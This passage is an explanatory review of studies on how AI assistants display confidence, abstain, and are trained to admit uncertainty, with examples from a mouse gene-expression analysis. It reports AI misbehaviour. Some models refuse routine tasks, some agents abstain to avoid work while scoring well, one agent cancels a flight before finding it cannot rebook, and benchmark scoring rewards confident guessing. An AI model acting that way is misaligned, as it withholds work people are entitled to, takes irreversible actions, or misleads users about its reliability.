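A good confidence figure helps only if people act on it. An effective display should make people accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject nearly as many right ones. A simple way to measure this is to see how much the display widens the gap between the share of right answers people accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. If people accept 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the gap is 30 percentage points.

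Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three displays in an experiment with 192 people. Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a chatbot that was right on four of them. All participants saw the same answers, and could open links or search the web before deciding. A control group saw no uncertainty information. The other three groups saw one of these displays:

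- a bar with a single score for the whole answer (output level)
- a diagram that split the answer into a claim and its supporting or opposing arguments, with a score for each (relation level)
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain (token level)

| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
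| Single score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Diagram of arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

No display noticeably widened the gap between agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong ones. Shaded words raised both by about the same amount. The single score seemed to do harm, but the gaps didn't differ significantly between groups, so that may be due to chance. The share of correct final answers stayed about the same, at 62–66%.

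People who saw the diagram checked the AI's answers less often. They followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The drop in searches may have done little harm, because they still searched on 34% of the questions where the AI was wrong, close to the control group's overall rate, and on only 16% of those where it was right. But although they searched more when the AI was wrong, they still agreed with about half of its wrong answers.

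The experiment provides better evidence about typical confidence figures than about the best possible display. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers deliberately didn't select its uncertainty scores for accuracy. The shading was also based on token probabilities, while the other two displays used the model's own statements of confidence, so differences between the shading and the other displays could come from the format or from the quality of the figures.

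### Percentages, labels and phrases

The wording of a warning may matter as well as its position. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had a model hedge some of its answers. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, opening with "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal phrase about uncertainty was less effective. But according to Poelitz and colleagues, the study showed that hedges made people less likely to accept the model's answers in general, without improving accuracy.

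In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested more formats on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and it appeared alone or with a percentage (85% or 30%), a high or low confidence label, the same label in a prominent bubble, source icons, or source icons with a phrase about how far the sources agreed.

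People rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale). Showing confidence as a label led to slightly more trust than showing it as a percentage, but this difference was no longer significant once people learned whether the answer was right. A wrong answer reduced trust in the chatbot more when it was given with high confidence than with low confidence.

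The confidence shown was deliberately unrelated to whether the answer was right, so it couldn't have helped anyone, but the experiment does show how strongly people respond to the signal. Even if the high and low figures had always been correct, the same response would have produced a difference of only 0.15 points, which is small given that one version of the signal was a fall from 85% to 30%. The participants were rating a screenshot and had no decision to make, and they might have paid more attention to an answer they planned to use.

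People may also have been unsure what the figure meant. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some read the figure as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer matched its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check again.

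### Hedging the right answers

The clearest success so far comes from Poelitz and colleagues, in an experiment with 210 people. Participants watched a recorded puzzle session in which a person described pieces and an AI picked them. They then decided whether to accept each choice or step in, for example by undoing it or asking for an explanation. The AI was right only 36% of the time, and most groups couldn't see which piece it had picked:

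| What participants got | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong choices | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| The same, with hedges wherever the AI was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

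The original messages were often vague, and people accepted the AI's right and wrong choices equally often. Precise descriptions of what the AI had done, with no confidence figure, widened the gap between the two acceptance rates by about 21 points. Participants could compare a description such as "a blue spiral" with the instruction and see that the AI had picked the wrong piece.

Adding hedges to known errors lowered acceptance of wrong choices by another 21 points and of right ones by only five, though people still accepted over a third of the wrong choices. The researchers used the correct answers to place the hedges, which no real assistant could do, so the result is an estimate of what an almost ideal warning could achieve.

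Hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty did more harm than good. Compared with the description alone, acceptance fell by seven points for wrong choices and by 18 for right ones, although neither change was statistically significant. Of the choices with a hedge, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all choices. The hedges were therefore placed almost at random, and they led people to reject right choices as well as wrong ones.

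The hedges were worded the same way in both groups, so the difference came from where they appeared. Developers should therefore measure how well a confidence figure separates correct answers from incorrect ones before showing it to users or using it to decide which answers to withhold.

### From lay participants to scientists

None of these displays was tested on scientists working with their own data. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded people with medical jobs and chose questions that most of the public couldn't answer. One participant reported checking carefully with web searches but still got half the questions wrong. A biologist can do more with a warning, because she knows the subject and can check the data or rerun the analysis. A display that failed with lay participants might therefore work for her.

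Experts have their own biases, however. In the mammogram experiment, even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the AI was wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. In one part of the game, players answered, saw two AI suggestions with confidence scores and explanations, and then decided on a final answer. When the players and the AI disagreed, the confidence scores were hardly better than chance at identifying who was right.

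The teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases and gave up a correct answer of their own for a wrong one in 1.7%. The first error rose to 64.5% when one AI system agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other was right. A scientist may be prone to the same error when she gets a confident answer that matches her hypothesis.

Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. This agrees with the puzzle experiment, where people did better once they could compare the AI's choice with the instruction. With practice, the players' share of wrong answers also fell from 28% to 18%. Scientists who use a tool for months could learn how far to trust its confidence figures, but only if they find out which results were right, which may take a year in biology rather than the seconds it takes in trivia.

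The effects in these experiments are unlikely to be the same size for scientists. The result for badly placed hedges should apply to them better, because even an expert can't use a confidence figure to tell right results from wrong ones if the figure is no higher on the right ones, although she may be quicker to ignore it.

### A display for the mouse study

For a data analysis, these findings favour showing what the assistant did and how the result held up when it ran again, with the confidence attached to each part of the result. Suppose the assistant finds 60 genes that respond to the drug. Its summary might read:

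> Sixty genes respond to the drug. Of these, 46 appeared in at least 18 of 20 separate runs. The other 14 appeared only in the 11 runs that dropped genes with missing values. These 14 are worth checking first. The analysis used all 24 mice in your file, 12 treated and 12 untreated. Another 20 runs, with the treatment labels shuffled among the mice, found 0 to 3 genes each. Laboratories have retested 150 genes that earlier analyses found in at least 18 of 20 runs, and confirmed 123 (82%). They confirmed 22 of 60 less stable genes (37%). These checks can't detect a mistake that affects every run, such as a wrong treatment label in the original file.

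From the opening lines, the biologist can see why she should check 14 particular genes and which choice they depend on. A single score for the whole list would hide this. The count of mice is equivalent to the precise description in the puzzle experiment. If the script had dropped half the animals without warning because their labels didn't match, the line would read "12 of the 24 mice", and she could see the problem without knowing any code.

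The shuffled runs show how many genes the method reports when there is no real signal. If they had produced 50 genes each, the 60 in the real data would mean very little, even if the same 60 appeared every time. The extra runs cost money, but a developer could often manage with fewer. In experiments by Rewolinski and colleagues, the conclusion for most datasets stopped changing within five runs, although the three most ambiguous datasets needed many more.

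The percentages come from laboratory results, so they have a clear meaning, unlike a figure the model supplies about itself. A new tool would have no record of such results, so it should leave the line out until it has one. The record would need to come from similar experiments, since a tool that does well on mouse livers may do badly on human tumours.

A display this detailed could also discourage outside checks, as the diagram of arguments did. Each gene should therefore link to a plot of its values in all 24 mice and to the code that produced it, so that the biologist can check the result directly. A developer could test the display by planting errors in some analyses, giving them to one group of scientists with the display and another without it, and comparing how many right and wrong results each group accepts.

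## Abstention: when an assistant should decline to answer

Abstention means declining to answer, with or without giving a reason. An assistant can abstain when a result is likely to be wrong, instead of showing the result with a warning. This protects scientists who would have ignored the warning, but they also lose any right answers that the assistant withholds.

### Four reasons to decline

An assistant may decline because of any of the three limits described earlier (its ability, the evidence or a restriction), or because the request is ambiguous. Each reason calls for a different next step:

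| Reason | Example from the mouse study | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot do this" | The assistant can't read the sequencing machine's file format | Convert the file, or use another tool or a human expert |
| "The data cannot answer this" | She asks whether the drug works better in females, but all 24 mice are male | Collect more data or ask a narrower question |
| "The question is ambiguous" | "Which genes respond most?" could mean the largest changes or the most certain ones | Choose a meaning |
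| "I am not permitted" | A safeguard blocks the request | Apply for access or try another provider |

If an assistant attributes its own failure to the data, a biologist may run an unnecessary experiment. Assistants can also decline easy tasks. In *DISCERN*, Anthropic's Fable model answered only 108 of 181 routine tasks, and the ones it declined included four that all eight comparison models solved perfectly.

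*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions that have no good answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists the benchmark's six kinds of question: those with missing context, a false premise, an unclear intent, a subjective answer, an answer that has changed since the model's training, or an answer that nobody knows yet. The last kind matters most to a scientist because it may be a research topic. It is also the hardest for an assistant to identify, because its search may have missed a paper that answers the question.

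An agent may find a reason to decline only after it has started work. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was sound and the other differed in a single detail that should have made the agent decline or ask a question. For example, a document's label might give one year and the official register another. An agent scored only if it handled both tasks correctly, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of the 17 models got less than half right. A model's skill at ordinary tasks was a poor predictor of its skill at abstaining.

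Some agents declined too late. One cancelled a flight before finding that it couldn't book a replacement. The laboratory equivalent would be an agent that overwrites the raw data and then reports that it can't finish the analysis.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how well a system abstains:

coverage = questions answered ÷ questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

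Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 20%. Now suppose it declines the 30 questions it is least confident about, 14 of which it would have gotten wrong. Six errors remain in 70 answers, so coverage falls to 70% and selective risk to 8.6%, but the scientist also loses 16 right answers.

The improvement depends on discrimination, the assistant's ability to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If it had declined 30 questions at random, it would have removed about six errors, leaving about 14 in 70 answers, and the selective risk would still be about 20%.

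Current models make this trade very differently. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight of them 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers. Every question included an option to abstain. In a second version, a wrong option replaced the right one, so abstaining was the only correct response. The published figures imply these results for four of the models:

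| Model | Answered, right option present | Share of those answers right | Answered, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 37% | about 92% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 64% | about 70% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94% | about 59% | 90% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 99.8% | about 58% | 98% |

Wilcox and colleagues count all of Astra's abstentions in the first version as false, because a right answer was available. But declining is reasonable when a model would otherwise answer incorrectly, and Astra's selective risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, was only about 8%, compared with 42% for Sol. Sol still gave more right answers, about 57 per 100 questions against Astra's 34.

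Removing the right option raised abstention by only five percentage points on average, and the change was statistically significant for two models, Astra and Fable 5.1. This partly reflects a lack of knowledge, since a model that has never learned a finding can't detect that it is missing from the options. Even so, Astra chose a wrong option on 26% of the questions that had no right one. No Arctic scientist checked the questions, so some of the answers marked as right may be wrong.

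### Setting the threshold

Whether Astra's caution is better than Sol's willingness to answer depends on what errors and silence cost. If an assistant has a probability p of being right, it should answer when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong answer < cost of silence

or, rearranged, when

p > 1 − (cost of silence ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

Suppose a wrong answer wastes ten hours of the biologist's time, and when the assistant declines, she spends one hour looking up the answer herself. The assistant should then answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. In the example of 100 questions, she loses 200 hours if the assistant answers everything, but 90 if it declines 30 (60 hours from the six remaining errors and 30 from looking up answers).

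If she loses five hours each time the assistant declines to answer, the threshold drops to 50%. She would then lose 210 hours if it declined the same 30 questions, slightly more than if it answered everything. By the same arithmetic, Astra would serve her better than Sol on the Arctic questions unless a declined question lost her more than about 60% as much time as an error. A provider that sets one threshold for all its users will therefore get it wrong for many of them.

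Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, assume that wrongly supporting a scientific claim is worse than wrongly rejecting it, and that abstaining carries no penalty. Under these assumptions, an assistant could minimise its total penalty by never answering. They avoid this by minimising selective risk at a given level of coverage, which also helps a developer who can't decide how heavily to penalise abstention.

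The rule also needs a calibrated p, since an overconfident assistant would answer too often.

### What conformal methods guarantee

A threshold that worked on past questions may not work on new ones. Conformal methods offer a statistical guarantee about new questions if those questions resemble the old ones in a specific sense.

Suppose an assistant must decide whether a drug raises, lowers or doesn't change a gene's activity, and assigns each answer a probability. The developer takes 99 past questions with known answers and ranks the probabilities that the assistant assigned to the right answers, from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 20%, the assistant from then on lists every answer to which it assigns at least 20%.

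If a new question is like the old ones, the list will contain its right answer at least 90% of the time. The probability assigned to the right answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the answer makes the list if that probability is in the first 90. The assistant can answer when the list has one entry and abstain when it has several.

The assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the old and new questions could have come in any order without changing the statistics. It fails if the developer used questions about mouse livers and the scientist asks about human tumours, or if the provider changes the model in between. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) similarly tunes a threshold on held-out questions, but explicitly claims no conformal guarantee because of such shifts.

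The guarantee also applies to all the lists taken together, not necessarily to the one-entry lists that the scientist sees as answers. Suppose the right answer is missing from 100 of 1,000 lists, as a 90% guarantee allows, and 500 lists have just one entry. If all 100 misses are among those 500, 20% of the answers the scientist sees are wrong.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) therefore aims at selective risk itself. It looks for a threshold at which

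P(answers and is wrong) − α × P(answers) ≤ 0

where α is the highest selective risk the user will accept. Dividing by P(answers) shows that this keeps selective risk at or below α.

A strict limit on errors can force a weak model to decline often. Suppose a model would get 80 of 100 questions right, and at most 5% of the answers it gives may be wrong. It can give at most four wrong answers alongside the 80 right ones, so it has to decline at least 16 questions, even if its confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a lower bound on abstention that holds for any data distribution.

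### Abstention on scientific claims

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested abstention with six models, from the small Flan-T5 to GPT-5.2, on two benchmarks. In SciFact, models judge whether the evidence supports a scientific claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In PubMedQA, they answer questions about biomedical abstracts with yes, no or maybe.

One system uses a model to break a claim into conditions that must all hold. A separate language model rates how strongly each sentence of evidence supports or contradicts each condition, and fixed rules turn these ratings into an answer. The system's confidence is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any essential condition. It abstains when its confidence is below a threshold.

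The researchers conclude that abstention often halves the risk and matters more than the choice of model. At the levels of coverage that most scientists would want, their own figures show much less:

| Benchmark and model | Risk at 100% coverage | At 90% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, GPT-5.2 | 60.5% | 55.9% | 50.6% |
| SciFact, Flan-T5 | 60.5% | 55.1% | 49.6% |
| PubMedQA, GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |
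| PubMedQA, Flan-T5 | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |

On PubMedQA, all six models had a higher selective risk (the error rate on the questions they answered) at 80% coverage than at 100%, because the answers they withheld were right more often than the ones they gave.

The confidence formula may be partly to blame, because one condition can determine the result. For the claim that a drug reduces scarring in mice by blocking a certain protein, confidence will be high if the evidence clearly shows that the drug reduces scarring, even if none of it mentions the protein. The weakest condition would be a better guide for a claim that needs every condition to hold.

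A more serious problem with the SciFact result is that the test included no claims that the evidence could settle, so it couldn't penalise a system for being too cautious. When the researchers switched off the evidence check, the system labelled the evidence insufficient for every claim and scored 100%, so "insufficient" must have been the right label every time. The 60% error rate is still a useful warning, because it means that the models found support or refutation in evidence that provided neither.

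### Questions that the data cannot answer

*InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) avoids doubts about the right label by generating its own data. The software invents a research project, fills folders with data files, and writes questions about them. Because it created the data, it can compute the exact answer or establish that there is none. One question asks for the median amount of glucose left after fermentation at a given temperature and acidity range. It would be unanswerable if no file covered those conditions, or if the glucose column held categories instead of numbers.

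Five models each answered 500 questions, using tools to explore the files. GPT-5.4 got the most right, at 49.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 43.7%. Both did better at recognising unanswerable questions. When they declared a question unanswerable, they were right between 80% and 83% of the time (precision), and they caught between 80% and 83% of the unanswerable questions (recall). The three open-weight models had high precision but low recall, so they were usually right when they declined but often answered when no answer existed.

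Bentham and Srikumar also sorted 100 wrong answers from each model by the first mistake in each. All the models had trouble selecting the right files and rows. Such a mistake can cause a false abstention. For example, an agent that misreads the date format can find no matching rows and report that the data can't answer the question. Counting the rows left after each filter would reveal the mistake.

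As in the supernova calculation, more data don't always help. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives the example of farmers who receive a subsidy for irrigation. Nobody has recorded how easily water passes through each field's soil, which affects both whether the farmer irrigates and how much soil erodes. Even a million rows on subsidies, irrigation and erosion can't give the average effect of irrigation on erosion without a further assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect in every field.

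One benchmark rewards abstention when the data and the stated causes can't determine an effect. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks with a definite right or wrong answer, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 81.4%. These scores include ordinary answers as well as abstentions, but they suggest that the newest model has improved a great deal. Models have more opportunity to answer from memory in real biology. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), agents reported in only 24% of runs that a marker gene was missing from the data.

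### Biology benchmarks with an "insufficient information" option

BixBench, a benchmark of bioinformatics analyses, can score the same questions with or without an option for insufficient information. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, report results for their own system, Deep Research, and for two older models:

| System | With the option | Without it |
|---|---|---|
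| Deep Research | 55.1% | 64.4% |
| Claude (older version) | 25% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 33% |

The scoring rewards guessing, because every question has an expert's answer and "insufficient information" always counts as an error, while a guess is sometimes right. The drop of 9 to 15 points therefore doesn't mean that the systems analysed the data less well. In the test of Deep Research, there was also a second model that chose the option for the agent after reading only its written answer. If the agent calculated 42.5% and none of the choices was close, the second model might pick "insufficient information" even though the agent had expressed no doubt.

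These scores are already out of date. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), published in September, reports a score of 82.4% on BixBench for its system. Biology benchmarks are also moving away from multiple choice. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) asks for open answers to questions about the literature, so a model has to abstain without a listed option to prompt it.

Open answers can still produce figures for coverage and risk. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) used questions whose answers lie deep in biology papers, and allowed GPT-5.4 to abstain:

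| Evidence available to the model | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 82.4% |
| Web search | 92.3% | 23.8% |
| Librarian, a search tool for the life sciences | 95.6% | 17.4% |

When given no evidence, the model answered every question and got more than four-fifths wrong. With web search, it declined about 8 questions in 100 and answered 22 wrongly, so it abstained on only about a quarter of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Better search let the model answer more questions and reduced the share of its answers that were wrong. Changing the threshold for abstaining is unlikely to do both.

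### How people respond to "I don't know"

AVA is an assistant for research on policy and economic development that answers only from World Bank reports. In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) followed its use by more than 2,200 people in 116 countries in 2025. Before AVA shows an answer, a checking model measures what share of the answer's claims the reports support and how well the sources agree. If either figure is too low, AVA replies that it doesn't know, explains why and suggests other ways to ask.

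At first AVA had a library of about 50 reports and declined 40% to 70% of queries. In July the team expanded the library to over 4,000 reports without changing the threshold, and the abstention rate fell below 10%. Most of the early abstentions were therefore due to the small library.

Most of the 20 users interviewed preferred an honest "I don't know" to a guess, but they acted on that answer in different ways.

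When AVA declined to answer, some users took it as a sign of a research gap, and one called it "half of the answer". This is risky, because AVA can report only that its own library lacks the evidence. A user who got no answer in June might have concluded that nobody had studied the question, even if AVA could answer it in August. A better message would name the library and give its size.

Others rephrased the question until they got an answer. This is sensible if the first search used the wrong word, but every attempt is another chance for an unsupported answer to pass the check. If the check wrongly passes 5% of unsupported answers, and the attempts are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one unsupported answer will pass in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Similar wordings tend to get similar results, so the real figure is probably lower. The assistant could show the earlier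 abstentions beside the answer so that the user knows how many attempts it took.

A few interviewees disliked getting no answer. One said that if AVA kept declining, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Another found the wording rude and would have preferred a suggestion such as "do you mean...?" If a user switches to a tool that answers everything, the abstention hasn't protected her from a wrong answer. The interviews may understate how often this happens, because people who had given up on AVA were less likely to volunteer. About 73% of users had only one session, although the study doesn't establish how many left because of abstentions.

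The study provides little evidence that AVA made people more productive. People with access reported saving no more time through AI than a control group without it. Those who came back for more sessions reported larger savings than those who didn't, but the difference was weak, and people who find a tool useful are more likely to return to it.

### Partial answers, best guesses and avoided work

For many requests, an assistant can answer one part and decline another. Suppose the biologist asks which of her 60 genes have a known link to liver scarring. The assistant finds good evidence on 45 of them but can't open the key papers on the other 15. If it declines the whole request, she loses 45 useful answers, but if it reports only on the 45, she may assume that the other 15 have no link. The assistant should list all 60 and note beside each of the 15 why it couldn't assess that gene.

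Judging a system only on the accuracy of its statements rewards it for leaving things out. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) had models write reports from records in which the researchers knew every important fact. The model whose statements were most accurate was not the most informative, and models told to be complete still included only about 60% of the important facts.

Some users need a best guess. If the biologist has enough tissue to test only one of two genes, and the sample will spoil tomorrow, she will choose one whether or not the assistant helps. Without help she has an even chance of choosing the wrong gene, so silence is half as harmful as a wrong answer, and the threshold formula gives a confidence threshold of 50%. An assistant that is 60% confident in one gene should say so and give its basis, for example two mouse studies and no human ones. It should keep the guess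 separate from its findings, because someone may later copy the guess into a paper without the caveat.

Abstention can also be a way to avoid work. An agent that opens one of five files and reports "insufficient data" will still score well on selective risk. An assistant could reach a selective risk of zero by answering one easy question correctly and declining the other 99. An abstention therefore needs evidence, just as an answer does. The agent should report which files or papers it opened, what it tried, and what stopped it. Paired tasks like those in *AgentAbstain* expose needless abstention, because an agent that declines a sound task fails the pair.

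These cases suggest four alternatives to a plain "I don't know":

| Design | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Answer part of the question | Requests that divide into separate items | The reader overlooks what is missing |
| Give a guess and its basis | Decisions that can't wait | The guess spreads as a finding |
| Ask a question | Ambiguous requests | Too many interruptions |
| Name the data that would settle it | Data that can't support an answer | A wasted experiment, if the agent misjudged the gap |

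A biologist at her desk can answer an assistant's question in a few seconds, but a question during an overnight run may stop the work until morning. Weidener and colleagues' system has a mode that pauses only for certain reasons, such as contradictory findings that affect the main hypothesis, a request with several readings, or next steps that lead in incompatible directions. For a small ambiguity, an agent could act on both readings and let the biologist choose between the results, but it should always stop and ask before taking an action it can't undo.

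Naming the missing data is the most useful response when the study is too small. For one gene chosen in advance, a common rule of thumb for the number of animals per group is

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

With 12 mice per group, a biologist has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 1.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a difference half that size, she would need four times as many mice, or 48 per group. If an assistant reports this calculation, she can check the arithmetic and decide whether the larger experiment is worth running.

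## Training models to report their limits

Training can make warnings, honest confidence figures and abstentions more common. A language model first learns to predict text. Most developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model gives each attempt a score (the reward), and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Under the most common kind of reward, admitting a limit never raises the score.

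### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

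Two models might each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. If one declines to answer the remaining 40, it scores 60. If the second guesses, it gets about four more right and scores about 64. The second model then ranks higher on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, although it gives about 36 wrong answers and the first gives none.

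A search tool doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better than admitting uncertainty whenever the search fails. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training produces false statements even if the training text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Many scientific findings also appear in only one paper, so a research assistant is likely to need to be able to decline to answer.

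### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If an answer has a probability p of being right, then

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which doesn't match its own formula.)

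| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 |

The model that guessed now scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, and the cautious one still scores 60. The same rule applied to the biologist's hours, with time in place of points. When a wrong answer wastes ten hours and a declined question takes one, t is 0.9 and the penalty is 9 points.

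The threshold has to appear in the question because the best behaviour depends on it. If the penalty is not stated, a cautious model will do well on some tests and a bold one on others. A model that can read the threshold could in principle do best on all of them.

*Nature* published a later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It includes a test of four leading models, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarises. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a model that declined every question would have.

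Moon ran similar tests on 12 versions of small open models. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered their abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points, when it should have raised it. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, the threshold made almost no difference. A high abstention rate can therefore result from the wording of a prompt, and a scientist can infer little from it about whether the model is weighing its chance of being right.

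### Training a model to follow the threshold

If stating the rule isn't enough, a developer can include the penalty in the training reward. An earlier attempt with varying thresholds failed because the model behaved the same way whatever threshold it was given. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a routine step in the training algorithm.

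The algorithm has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Consider a group of eight attempts in which the model answers wrongly six times and declines twice:

| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a wrong answer | 1 | 9 |
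| Training signal for a wrong answer, with the division | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Training signal without the division | −0.25 | −2.25 |

The division cancels the size of the penalty, so the model gets the same signal at both thresholds. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve the difference, and these were rare. He and colleagues removed the division. Because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1, they also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable.

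The smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, learned to decline more questions when asked for higher accuracy. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the target. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, even the larger model's accuracy was 37 percentage points below the target on average. A biologist's question about a little-studied gene is more like the questions in that test than the school mathematics problems on which the model did well.

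Trained abstention can also be fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and at 0.75 it answered only 1% of questions. When the prompt began "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered at least 93%. A scientist could unknowingly lose the signal by making a harmless request about format.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also learn to attach a confidence figure to every answer, which leaves the scientist to choose the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with this reward:

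reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer's real chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model earns the most by stating its actual chance of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

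Without the correctness term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding the term prevents this with the Brier score but not with every scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, a model's best answer with an accurate confidence of 30% would earn about −0.31 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given at 0%, would earn 0.

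This reward is closely related to the threshold penalty. A model that states 80% confidence is in effect choosing to answer at every threshold up to 0.8 and decline above it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging a rescaled version of the penalty over all thresholds gives the same combination of correctness and Brier score.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that came with supporting paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including mathematics and general knowledge:

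| Model | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with the confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The confidence term barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions. On the other sets, ordinary training made calibration worse than before, while the new reward halved the error. An error of 0.21 is still large, so a model calibrated on one field may not be calibrated on a scientist's own. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty helped much less than the reward, lowering its calibration error on similar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

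Several papers extend the method. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to give several possible answers, which would suit a biologist with competing hypotheses. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after calibration training, stated confidences on coding problems cluster at a few values that right and wrong answers share. It argues that a new reward can't fix this as long as the model writes its confidence as text, and proposes a separate numerical output.

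### Confessions

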